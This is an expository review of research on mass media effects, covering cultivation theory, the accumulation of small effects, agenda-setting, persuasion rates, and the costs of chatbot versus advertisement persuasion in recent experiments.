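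To test the theory, researchers recorded a week of television drama every year from 1967 and coded what happened and to whom. They then looked for ways television differed from life and asked the public about them. For example, if violent crime is much more common on television than in life, heavy viewers should overestimate it more than otherwise similar light viewers. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, combined 3,842 estimates from 406 samples and found an average correlation of 0.107. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) If half of all people were heavy viewers and half gave the answer that television suggests, a correlation of that size would mean that about 55 per cent of heavy viewers gave it, against 45 per cent of light viewers. The relationship had stayed fairly stable over five decades and was stronger for total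 viewing than for particular kinds of programme, as Gerbner's theory predicts.

Gerbner expected small differences between heavy and light viewers, because light viewers live in the same culture and may watch several hours of television a day themselves. He compared these differences to changes in the climate, where a shift of a few degrees in the average temperature is enough to bring on an ice age. The comparison is fair as a warning that a small change in a whole population can have large consequences. But a shift in the average temperature is already a change in the whole system. A shift in the whole population due to television would have to be inferred from the gap between heavy and light viewers, and whether it has happened is in dispute.

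The correlation could also overstate television's influence. People who are anxious about crime may stay at home and watch more television. Gerbner and colleagues compare viewers within the same demographic groups, which helps. But they dismiss the question of which comes first as misleading, since people are born into a world with television. That may describe people's lives well, but anyone who claims that television causes the beliefs still has to answer the question. Hermann and colleagues found larger effects in smaller samples, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Morgan and Shanahan were also among Gerbner's co-authors. And some psychologists suspect that in certain fields almost any two things a survey measures will correlate at up to about 0.10. Cultivation research therefore makes a slow, shared influence plausible without showing how large it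 is.

### When small effects matter

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, defend small effects more generally. They think researchers undervalue them partly because they often square correlations to get the share of variance explained. In one example, you toss a nickel and a dime and win the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with your winnings is twice as high (0.89 against 0.45). Squaring the correlations gives 80 and 20 per cent, which makes the dime seem four times as important. They also compare psychological effects with familiar ones, such as the correlation of about 0.14 between taking a painkiller like ibuprofen and feeling less pain. They regard a correlation of 0.05 as very small for a single event but possibly important over a few hundred events.

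They imagine a political consultant choosing between two television advertisements for an audience of 30 million, one of which proved more persuasive in experiments, by a correlation of 0.05. They call the choice obviously consequential, and it would be, but 0.05 is a large effect by the standards of political advertising. If opinion is evenly divided, it amounts to 5 percentage points, or 1.5 million people. Coppock and colleagues estimated the full effect of an advertisement, not just the difference between two, at 0.7 of a point, which would yield 210,000 supporters in the same audience.

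The number of people a message persuades is the percentage it persuades multiplied by the size of its audience, so a larger audience raises the number but not the percentage. The effects of repeated messages add up less easily within one person, because most of the change from one message has to last until the next, which then has to move the person's opinion further.

Funder and Ozer admit that small effects often fail to accumulate, because people get used to a repeated stimulus and respond to it less, or stop responding. However, they point out that the consequences can accumulate even when the effect itself does not. If someone comes home from a bad job slightly more likely to quarrel with their spouse, and recovers every night, two years of extra quarrels may still damage the marriage. Persuasion that leads to frequent actions could work the same way. An advertisement that makes people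 a little more likely to buy a drink adds to sales each time they see it, even if they forget it by the next morning. This applies less to voting, because elections come years apart and a change of mind that fades before polling day has no effect on the vote.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worry that psychologists now accept small effects as automatically as they once dismissed them. They looked at 48 works that cited a recent defence of small effects. In 31 of them, the writers used it to justify the importance of a finding, and none of the 48 considered reasons why the finding might not matter.

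They argue that accumulation needs its own evidence, because several things could prevent it. People may tire of a message or resist it. Some states of mind return to their usual level after a disturbance, as happiness often does when people's circumstances change. Effects can also reach a ceiling. Milgram and colleagues had groups of people look up at an empty sky and counted how many passers-by did the same. Increasing the group beyond five had little additional effect. Similarly, if someone has already heard a rumour from five friends, hearing it from a sixth may have little effect.

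The same standard applies to people who think that small effects are unimportant. Anvari and colleagues want them to explain why nothing in ordinary life will amplify the effect, or why whatever weakens it will outweigh whatever amplifies it. They therefore can't assume by default that small effects don't accumulate and leave their opponents to prove otherwise.

### How many influences an opinion can have

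There is a mathematical limit on how many strong influences one outcome can have. Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2021), in *The piranha problem*, take their title from the saying that a tank with many piranhas in it will soon have far fewer. Suppose that p causes are independent, meaning that exposure to one tells you nothing about exposure to the others, and that each has a correlation of at least τ with the same outcome. Then:

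τ ≤ 1/√p

The shares of variance explained by independent causes add up, and the total can't exceed 100 per cent. An opinion can therefore have at most 11 independent causes that each correlate with it at 0.3, 100 at 0.1, or 400 at 0.05.

Tosh and colleagues' main example is a 1996 experiment in which students who unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked away 13 per cent more slowly than other students. Other researchers later failed to replicate it. Tosh and colleagues ask what would follow if the result were true and 100 such unnoticed stimuli each had an effect of that size. If each stimulus were present about half the time, people's walking speed could easily rise or fall by a factor of 1.8 for no reason they could see, which is absurd. If each effect were only 1 per cent, the typical variation would be about 5 per cent, which is believable.

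The argument is therefore not an objection to Cunningham, who mentions it and describes it as roughly the opposite of his own problem. Many small effects can coexist where many large ones can't, but that doesn't show that the small effects exist, and Tosh and colleagues say their theorems can't be applied directly to data.

By their reasoning, the total effect depends heavily on whether the influences push the same way. Suppose that 100 influences each move an attitude by 1 point and that each is equally likely to push up or down. Most of them cancel out, so the total is typically about 10 points, and it reaches 100 only if they all push the same way. A large total requires messages that mostly agree, as Gerbner believed television's did. This is consistent with the mathematics, since the limit loosens when people who meet one influence also tend to meet the others.

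The limit also shows why experiments on single messages can't settle the matter. Cunningham speaks of millions of effects. If a million independent influences were equally correlated with an opinion, each correlation could be no higher than 0.001, and an experiment would need nearly 4 million participants to distinguish it from zero. We would therefore expect an ordinary experiment to find no effect whether his account is right or the messages do nothing.

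For small effects to add up to a large influence on society, they must last long enough for later messages to build on earlier ones, or lead to actions that count each time. People must not have grown used to the messages or already be as persuaded as they will get. The messages must also mostly push in the same direction, and those of rival campaigns don't. A claim that a particular party, company or AI system has a large influence also requires that its messages make up, or shape, a large share of what people hear. The differences between societies that Cunningham points to can't establish this, because they reflect what people hear from every source.

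## The case that individual attitude change is the wrong measure

Some sociologists and communication researchers think media influence society mainly by settling which questions people argue about, which opinions seem normal and what politicians believe the public wants. They therefore object that the debate over whether small effects stay small or add up starts from changes in individual attitudes. If they are right, a researcher could measure a message's effect on attitudes perfectly and still miss most of its influence.

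### Gitlin's critique of the Columbia studies

Gitlin (1978) made the best-known version of this argument in *Media Sociology*, which attacked the Columbia tradition that Lazarsfeld had founded. Researchers in that tradition looked for short-term, measurable changes in people's attitudes or behaviour, found few that they could attribute to the media, and concluded that the media matter little in forming public opinion. Gitlin thought their definition of an effect had almost guaranteed that conclusion. He focused on the interviews in Decatur because Katz and Lazarsfeld's book about them had become the founding text of the field.

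Gitlin complains that researchers generalized too easily from brief studies. Each study followed a single item, such as a product or an opinion, for a short time, and readers drew conclusions about broadcasting as a whole. Gitlin quotes the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had supervised the fieldwork in Decatur and doubted that anyone could understand the media by studying only people whom the media had "saturated" for almost a generation.

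Interviews in June and August 1945 can't show what decades of radio did to the women of Decatur. Katz and Lazarsfeld said much the same. Gitlin quotes their warning that it "would be a mistake" to infer the media's long-run power from short-run effects, and a footnote where they say they finished the study before television became common. He objects that they put most of these warnings in footnotes and wrote the rest of the book as if its findings held for any period, and that later researchers forgot the warnings.

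Gitlin also argues that the Decatur study treated stability as the absence of influence. Its interviewers asked about influence only when a woman had changed her mind. But a woman who kept her opinion might have begun to waver before a friend or a newspaper article persuaded her to keep it. More generally, in his view, people who keep the same opinion while the world changes around them need explaining as much as people who switch. Media that reinforce an opinion without changing it may be preparing people to act on it.

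This is a sound criticism of the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the media kept anyone's opinion from changing. As in Erie County, opinions could stay stable whether the media had a great deal of influence or none.

Gitlin found better support in a remark by Klapper, by then head of research at CBS Television. Klapper guessed that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans had heard of Fidel Castro a few months before he came to power. A year later Americans knew a great deal about him and mostly agreed about him, and nearly all of them could have learned about him only from the media. A survey of changes in opinion will miss opinions formed this way.

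Gitlin's third complaint is that the study treated buying and politics alike. Katz and Lazarsfeld applied one theory to household products, fashion, films and public affairs, so a new brand of coffee counted the same as a new opinion on a public issue. The Decatur data support Gitlin on this point. When interviewers found people the women had named as advisers, 71 per cent of the shopping advisers and 61 per cent of the fashion advisers confirmed giving the advice, but only 37 per cent of the public affairs advisers did. Among people named as having received advice, 57, 56 and 38 per cent confirmed it. Katz and Lazarsfeld suggested that men, who gave much of the political advice, might have remembered these conversations poorly. Even if they did, the study has little confirmed evidence of personal influence in politics.

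The figure hardest to reconcile with the two-step flow also concerns public affairs. Between June and August, 58 per cent of opinion changes involved no personal contact that the woman could remember. Gitlin thinks this refutes the theory and fits the old idea that media act directly on the public. He is right that the figure should have featured in the book's general conclusions. However, the other 42 per cent did involve a personal contact. A woman who remembered no conversation might also have forgotten one, or might have reacted to events in the summer when the Second World War ended. Gitlin himself doubts that people can reliably report what changed their minds. He can fairly use such reports against a theory that depends on them, but not to show that the media acted directly.

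### Katz's reply and the problem of testing

Katz replied in 1987 that the Columbia researchers had studied short-run decisions, and that only their critics treated these as the whole of communications research. The warnings that Gitlin quotes support Katz on this point. Katz also noticed that Gitlin was inconsistent in accusing the researchers of giving marketers and politicians powerful tools of persuasion while arguing that the effects of persuasion are invisible in the short run.

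Katz accepted part of the critique. He thought Gitlin's strongest argument was that power is a lasting state rather than a series of occasions when one person changes another's mind. The media's power might therefore lie in slowing change. If so, the reinforcement that had disappointed researchers was the strong effect they had been looking for.

Katz's reply clears the Columbia researchers of much of the blame, but it doesn't justify the inference that people later drew from their work. If the studies covered only short-run decisions, they are not evidence that the media have little influence overall. The same is true of modern experiments on single advertisements.

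A serious weakness of Gitlin's argument is that no survey of attitudes could count against its claim that the media are powerful. If the public changes its mind, the media may have caused the change, and if it doesn't, the media may have prevented one. Katz recognized this problem and called it "a nice puzzle" to test whether change would come faster without the media. The claim may still be true, but anyone who makes it should name some other result that would count against it. They would need to say what the media are supposed to have changed and find a comparison that shows what would have happened without them. Researchers have done this better for some collective effects than for others.

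### The agenda, the climate of opinion and the politicians

Agenda-setting, the influence of the news on which issues people consider important, can change the result of an election without changing anybody's opinion on an issue. Suppose 60 of 100 voters trust the Blue party more on the economy, and 55 of the same 100 trust the Red party more on immigration. If everyone votes on the economy, Blue wins 60 to 40. If the news mostly covers immigration and everyone votes on that, Red wins 55 to 45. An experiment that measured only which party people trusted on each issue would find no effect.

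In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the study that gave agenda-setting its name. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues the government should concentrate on. They also coded how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes gave to each issue. Across five issues, including foreign policy and law and order, the correlation between the emphasis in major news stories and the voters' judgements was 0.967.

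That is a very high correlation, but it is based on only five issues. It doesn't measure how strongly the news affected any one voter, and it can't show whether the coverage or the voters' concern came first. Editors may have covered what their readers already cared about, and both may have been responding to the Vietnam War and the riots of that year. Later experiments gave better evidence of cause. In the 1980s Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people television newscasts that they had edited to include extra stories about one national problem, and the viewers came to rate that problem as more important.

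Those experiments still measured individuals. They measured how important people thought a problem was, whereas a persuasion study would have measured what people thought should be done about it. Agenda-setting is therefore a good reason to measure more than attitudes, but not a reason to give up individual-level experiments. Katz thought agenda-setting was also compatible with limited effects. He suggested that people defend their opinions against persuasion but are less on their guard against information.

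The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a different process in the 1970s, which she called the spiral of silence. People who fear isolation watch for signs of what others think and keep quiet if they seem to be in the minority. Their silence makes the minority look smaller than it is, so more of its members keep quiet. Suppose a town of 1,000 people divides evenly on a question, but 200 people on one side speak up and only 100 on the other. Anyone who judges by what they hear will think one side outnumbers the other by two to one. The media matter because they tell people what everyone else supposedly thinks, and people who rarely talk with others have few other ways to find out.

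Tests of the spiral of silence have found modest effects. When Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined the existing studies in 2018, the correlation between sensing support for one's opinion and being willing to express it was about 0.10. That is roughly as weak as the link between watching television and believing what it shows, on which cultivation theory depends. The spiral of silence therefore can't replace the argument about small effects, because it also depends on whether a small tendency accumulates, in this case until one side falls silent.

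Messages can also have consequences because powerful people believe the messages persuade others. W. Phillips Davison began a 1983 paper with a story from the Second World War. Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima. The leaflets told the soldiers that this was a white man's war. The next day the army withdrew the unit. Davison found no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but they had apparently affected the officers. An experiment on the soldiers would have found no persuasion and missed the leaflets' effect on the officers, who withdrew the unit.

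Politicians can badly misjudge public opinion. *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (Bennett and Iyengar, 2008) reports an experiment by the polling firm Gallup just before the invasion of Iraq, which found that 29 per cent of Americans wanted the war and would have been upset if it had not happened, 30 per cent opposed it and would have been upset if it had, and 41 per cent would not have been upset either way. Polls for news organisations, which pressed people to give an opinion, put support at between 65 and 71 per cent. A politician who read only the headlines would have seen strong support for the war. The difference shows how large such a mistake could be, though not that any politician acted on the polls.

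Bennett and Iyengar suspect that campaign advertising also has an effect of this overlooked kind. Two campaigns may leave the vote unchanged while convincing the public that all politicians are manipulative. Researchers who compare the candidates' ratings would find that neither gained on the other. Distrust of politicians is easy to measure, though, so the idea could be tested and shown to be wrong.

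### An experiment on the national conversation

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, showed that researchers can test a collective effect by experiment, in this case whether news coverage makes a country talk about a subject. If they had shown articles to some people and not to others, the readers might have talked to the non-readers and spoiled the comparison. They therefore randomised weeks instead of people and treated the whole United States as a single participant.

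The researchers spent nearly five years persuading competing news organisations to cooperate. Of the 48 outlets that took part, 33 joined the main experiments. Most were small, and the median outlet was about the size of *The Progressive*, a political magazine. For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a more specific subject within it. The journalists wrote their articles as usual but avoided breaking news. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly picked one for publishing the articles. In the other week, the outlets carried on as normal.

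The articles produced 13,166 additional social media posts in the policy area over the week. The effects were similar for men and women, for supporters of different parties and across regions. The Harvard Gazette, the university's news service, reported that discussion rose by more than 62 per cent, but King and colleagues expressed the week's extra posts as a share of a single day's normal volume. If 13,166 posts are 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume, a normal day has about 21,000 posts and a normal week about 147,000. Discussion over the whole week therefore rose by about 9 per cent, which is still a large increase for about three small outlets to produce.

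The Harvard Gazette reported that the balance of opinion in the posts could also shift by several percentage points. This doesn't mean that several per cent of Americans changed their minds. Perhaps nobody did, and the articles only prompted people who already agreed with them to post. From Gitlin's point of view, that would still be influence, because politicians and other citizens see the posts, not people's unspoken opinions. The experiment did not test whether politicians noticed, and one week of extra discussion is far from a lasting change in the national agenda.

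King later worked on experiments with a major outlet, this time on what individual citizens know and think. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) describe four of them, on subjects including the economy and crime, in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. As the title indicates, they concluded that such outlets have limited influence. The 2017 study used different outlets and methods, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the news could, without contradiction, have limited influence on what people think and much more on what they talk about.

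King and colleagues' 2017 study weakens the excuse that collective influence is too diffuse to test. If the articles in the study had produced no extra discussion, that would have counted against the idea that media set the agenda.

### Old findings and new audiences

Gitlin and his opponents may both be arguing about social and media conditions that no longer exist. Bennett and Iyengar distinguish the 1940s, when the Columbia researchers did their interviews, from the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1940s, Americans belonged to parties, churches and unions that helped them interpret the news, and few had a television. By the 1960s and 1970s, those ties were weakening, and three television networks gave much the same news to a combined audience of more than 70 million. Perhaps half of these viewers had little interest in the news and were waiting for the comedy that followed. Bennett and Iyengar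 associate strong media effects with this later period.

Cable television and the internet then gave people more choice over what they watched and read. Between 1968 and 2003 the networks' news lost more than 30 million viewers. Some people stopped watching news, and others looked for news that suited them. In an experiment, Iyengar and Kyu Hahn showed people the same headlines with the labels of different news organisations. Republicans preferred stories labelled Fox News, and Democrats avoided them, even when the stories were about travel or sport. Bennett and Iyengar concluded that messages would mostly reach people who already agreed with them, bringing a new period of minimal effects on attitudes. They expected agenda-setting to be less affected.

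Bennett and Iyengar accept Gitlin's point that findings from 1945 may not apply to later media, but they draw a conclusion about persuasion that he would not have liked. In 2010, R. Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason objected that Bennett and Iyengar had repeated the old mistake of counting only changed attitudes as effects, when strengthening an attitude is also an effect. They also cited evidence that people look for news they agree with but don't systematically avoid the rest, and argued that people who choose a message may think harder about it and remember it longer.

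Bennett and Iyengar, in *Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, answered that this doesn't solve the basic problem. When audiences select themselves, researchers can't tell from a survey whether Fox News makes its viewers conservative or conservatives watch Fox News. A loyal audience may still be influenced, as Holbert and colleagues argue, but Bennett and Iyengar are right that finding loyal viewers with strong opinions doesn't show that influence.

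Chatbots fit neither period well. People choose when to use them and what to ask, just as they choose a cable channel. But someone who asks a chatbot about a tax or a vaccine may not have picked it for its politics. In that way, they resemble the viewers who sat through the news while waiting for a comedy.

### The same argument about AI

Critics of AI persuasion experiments now make complaints like Gitlin's. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that most of these experiments define persuasion as a short-term change between surveys taken before and after the conversation. They reread the transcripts of a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants thought the chatbot was naive for trusting official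 sources, and others thought liberals program all chatbots. A survey would show only that these people kept their beliefs. Wardle and colleagues want to know whether the conversation also hardened those beliefs or left people more suspicious of AI in general.

They add that the researchers didn't fully control what they were testing. The chatbot produced 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions, and often used counselling techniques that nobody had asked it to use. Even so, if chance decides who talks to the chatbot, the experiment gives the average effect of talking to it, whatever it says. It can't show which part of the conversation caused that effect, or whether another model with the same instructions would do as well. Wardle and colleagues call randomised experiments essential, but they also want researchers to read the transcripts, interview participants and follow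 them for longer.

Nearly everything on their list concerns the relationship between a user and a chatbot, and they say little about institutions. The institutional worry is that a few companies decide which positions a chatbot supports with good arguments. A company chooses the training data, the standing instructions and the subjects its model avoids. Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot for the best arguments on both sides of a proposed tax, and it gives three good arguments for the tax and three feeble ones against. The answers aren't meant to persuade anybody, and each may have a tiny effect, but the same tilt appears in every conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues worried about who controls the most persuasive models, but in this example the company would have power even if nobody used its model for a campaign.

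There is some evidence that a tilt of this kind can matter. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one answer. These people were more likely to argue for the answer their assistant favoured, and their opinions in a later survey leaned the same way. The experiment doesn't show that any company deliberately biases its assistant like this.

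The objection to Gitlin also applies to this worry. If shifts in opinion and failures to shift both count as evidence of the suppliers' power, no result could count against the claim. But the worry can be tested. Researchers could ask models from several companies to argue both sides of a hundred issues, assign people at random to read the arguments, and compare how far each side moves them. A gap on one issue might only mean that one side has the better case, but a gap that appears in only one company's model would point to the company. If the models argued both sides about equally well across the hundred issues, there would be much less reason to worry about those models.

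That test would show whether a tilt exists, but not whether it changes public debate. To find that out, a company would have to change how its model argues only in randomly chosen places or weeks, and let outsiders measure what people talk about. King and colleagues needed nearly five years to get a comparable agreement from a few dozen small news outlets.

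## The case for multiplying effect by exposure

Supporters of the fourth position multiply the effect on one person by other numbers, such as how many people receive the message and how much of the effect remains outside the study. They estimate each number as well as they can and work out the result, so they don't have to decide in advance whether small effects matter. The calculation also shows them which number the result depends on most.

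For one message, the full calculation is:

aggregate change = (share exposed × effect in the study × carry-over × persistence × spillover multiplier) − offset from other messages

Carry-over is the fraction of the study's effect that appears when people come across the same message in ordinary life. Persistence is the fraction that remains when it matters, for example on polling day. The spillover multiplier accounts for people who hear the message second-hand, so it is 1 if nobody passes the message on and 1.5 if conversations increase its influence by half. The offset is the influence to subtract because people would otherwise have seen something equally persuasive or because opponents reply to the message.

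Suppose a video in favour of a new tax reaches 20 per cent of a country's 10 million adults. In a study, it raised support for the tax by 5 percentage points. Only a fifth of that carries over to ordinary viewing, half of what carries over lasts until the referendum, and conversations add another fifth. Then:

20% × 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.12 percentage points

Suppose a video wins over 12,000 people to a tax. If it replaced another video for the same tax that would have won over 5,000, the net gain is 7,000. If opponents then reply with a video that wins 7,000 people back, the net gain is zero.

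Much of the earlier disagreement is about particular terms in this formula. Simon and Altay think that few people will be exposed to AI propaganda and that little of its measured effect will carry over. Cunningham thinks that some effects persist for decades and that a lifetime's messages add up. The formula covers only one message, and adding up its results to estimate the influence of a whole campaign is correct only if the hundredth message works as well as the first. The formula also doesn't answer Gitlin, because a measured change in support for a tax doesn't show whether the country has started arguing about taxes instead of schools.

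Multiplying averages can also mislead when the people who receive a message differ from the people in the study. Suppose a message moves half the population by 10 points and the other half not at all, so a representative study finds an average effect of 5 points. If the message reaches a random 20 per cent of the population, the population average moves by 1 point. If that 20 per cent includes only people who can be moved, the average moves by 2 points, and if it includes only people who can't, the average doesn't change. The last case is a real possibility for political misinformation, because the small minority who read most of it tend to agree with it already.

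### The persuasion rate

Economists often work in the opposite direction. They observe a change in a whole group and want to know how persuasive the message was for those who received it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of studies on consumers, voters, donors and investors, compare very different campaigns with a measure called the persuasion rate. It is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already convinced:

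f = 100 × (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action the message promotes, eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would have taken the action without the message. Researchers usually can't observe y0, so they use yC instead.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of leaflets that urge people to vote and raise turnout by 1 percentage point. An effect that small can still reflect a high persuasion rate. Suppose only 10 per cent of the treatment group received a leaflet, and 80 per cent of people would have voted anyway. The leaflets could then have changed the behaviour of only 2 per cent of the group (10 per cent × 20 per cent). They changed the behaviour of 1 per cent, so the persuasion rate is 50 per cent.

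Both figures describe the same mailing, and the 50 per cent is not evidence that it greatly influenced the election. The campaign would gain more votes by delivering the leaflets to more people, although the new readers might be harder to persuade.

The adjustment can change which of two effects looks larger. In one of the reviewed experiments, a clothing company sent some customers 17 catalogues and others 12. The extra catalogues raised the share who bought something from 33.9 to 36.7 per cent among infrequent customers, and from 66.8 to 69.1 per cent among frequent ones. The rise was larger among infrequent customers, but the persuasion rate was higher among frequent ones (6.9 per cent against 4.2), because two-thirds of them would have bought something anyway, which left fewer to persuade.

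DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate depends on the message, the audience's prior beliefs and the sender's motives, so a rate measured in one campaign can't be assumed to hold in another. *The New York Times*'s predictable endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 had a rate of 2 per cent, while a less predictable endorsement of him in Denver had a rate of 6.5 per cent.

A more basic problem is that the usual formula often overstates the causal persuasion rate, as *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows. The paper defines this rate as the chance that someone who would not have acted without the message acts after receiving it. The leaflet example could overstate it because the formula assumes that the people who received a leaflet were as likely to vote anyway as everyone else. If only 60 per cent of them would have voted, there were twice as many non-voters to persuade than the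 formula assumes, and the true rate is 25 per cent. The number of extra votes is the same in both cases, so an error in the persuasion rate does not necessarily affect the estimate of aggregate influence.

### Why the size of the audience usually matters more

A message can have a large influence on a population because it is unusually persuasive or because unusually many people see it. Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the second reason is far more common. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

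Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and persuades 1 per cent of them, or 100 people. A post that is three times as persuasive and reaches the same number wins over 300. A typical post that reaches a million people wins over 10,000. In an experiment, the more persuasive post would rank first of the three, because each post would be shown to the same number of people.

Studies of AI give some support to the claim that persuasiveness varies little. In the first experiment of Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison of chatbots, four models argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The most persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4, raised the share of people in favour by 22.4 percentage points, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 18.8. The best model was only about a fifth more effective than the worst, whereas one company's chatbot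 can easily have several times as many users as another's.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the best-known demonstration of the argument in *Science* in 2024. They wanted to know how much Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. In experiments with more than 18,000 people, they measured how 130 headlines about vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to train a statistical model that predicted the effect of about 13,000 other stories, and multiplied each prediction by the number of times American users had seen the story in early 2021.

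False stories that fact-checkers had flagged were more harmful per view but received only about 0.3 per cent of all views of vaccine stories. Unflagged stories, many of them accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, reached much larger audiences. The *Chicago Tribune*'s report of a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his injection got nearly 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on vaccines lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as the flagged falsehoods did.

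The absolute size of the loss is much less certain than this ratio. People stated their intentions in a survey straight after reading a headline, and nobody knows how much of the effect would carry over to someone scrolling past it on a phone. But both kinds of story were headlines on the same website, so a similar share of the effect would probably carry over for each. If that share were a tenth, the loss would be a tenth as large and the ratio would still be 46. The ranking would reverse only if the effect of the flagged stories carried over more than 46 times as well as that of the others, which is hard to believe, although people who went looking for the flagged stories may have read them more carefully.

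Tappin's argument is about digital content, and it works best when the messages being compared are of the same kind. Persuasiveness varies enormously across methods and requests. The persuasion rates in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's table range from 0.01 per cent, for local newspaper reports of a company's earnings prompting investors to trade its shares, to nearly 30 per cent, for door-to-door fund-raisers seeking donations to a university centre. A gap of that size could outweigh a large difference in audience. The argument is also of little use to a campaign that has already bought all the airtime it can afford, because such a campaign can gain only by choosing a better advertisement.

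A chatbot is a different kind of message from a television advertisement, so the general argument doesn't show which has more influence. We would have to quantify the influence of each.

### The price of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both effect and exposure. They measured persuasive effects in two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, then combined these with estimates of what it would cost a campaign to get voters to watch an advertisement or talk to a chatbot.

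The first experiment, on the same tuition policy, had 5,150 participants. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described good students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to listen, show compassion and answer objections. The control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Whether the chatbot said it was a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

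A three-minute video is longer than a normal political advertisement, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered transgender people's use of toilets and opposition to a higher minimum wage, a conservative position. The chatbot again did no better than the advertisements. Both raised the share of people who agreed by almost exactly the same amount, and the advertisements moved the five-point ratings slightly more.

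These experiments paid people to take part. To find out how many would talk to a political chatbot in ordinary life, the researchers bought ads from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to have a conversation. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. When they offered a $1 gift card, they spent about $264 in all and got 102. That time, 8,253 people saw the invitation and 73 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers put the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, at $2.39 a conversation, but Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

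The researchers calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the chance of persuading them. In the first experiment, both methods increased support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. A conversation through Prolific cost $2.39, so using the later figure, the cost per persuaded voter was $2.39 / 0.05, or about $48. For the two Meta campaigns, it was $53 and $74.

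For advertisements, the researchers priced YouTube videos that viewers can't skip at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view. They didn't think these would work as well as a video that participants had been told to watch carefully, so they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. With that figure, an advertisement would persuade 0.05 per cent of its viewers, and each person persuaded would cost $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

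The preprint therefore put the cost at $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for advertisements. The range Hedrih reported, which goes up to $75, comes from the version later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The comparison heavily discounts advertisements but does not discount chatbots, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They add that, judging by the transcripts, participants from Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta, so its effect in ordinary life may be smaller than in the experiments.

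The table below applies the same prices at different levels of carry-over.

| Share of the study's effect that carries over | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisement | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.67 | $80–123 |
| 14% (median expert answer) | $7 | $343–529 |
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. If the experts' median answer for advertisements is right, advertisements cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots cost roughly 7 to 10 times as much even if their full effect carries over. If chatbots do keep their full effect, advertisements are cheaper than all three ways of recruiting for a chatbot once more than about 2 per cent of the advertisements' effect carries over.

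The ranking depends almost as much on the price of a view. Google's figures for these advertisements were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, while the $50 figure came from political professionals recalling what they had paid in 2024. At Google's prices, advertisements cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even with the lowest assumed carry-over. Chatbots are cheaper only if the $50 price and the low carry-over are both right.

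The researchers call this a "bounding exercise" and mean their assumptions to favour the chatbot as much as possible. Their main conclusion is that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning. If chatbots barely beat advertisements even under these assumptions, more realistic ones only strengthen that conclusion. But the study gives no good reason to believe that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes, though a reader who sees $48 beside $100 will naturally think so.

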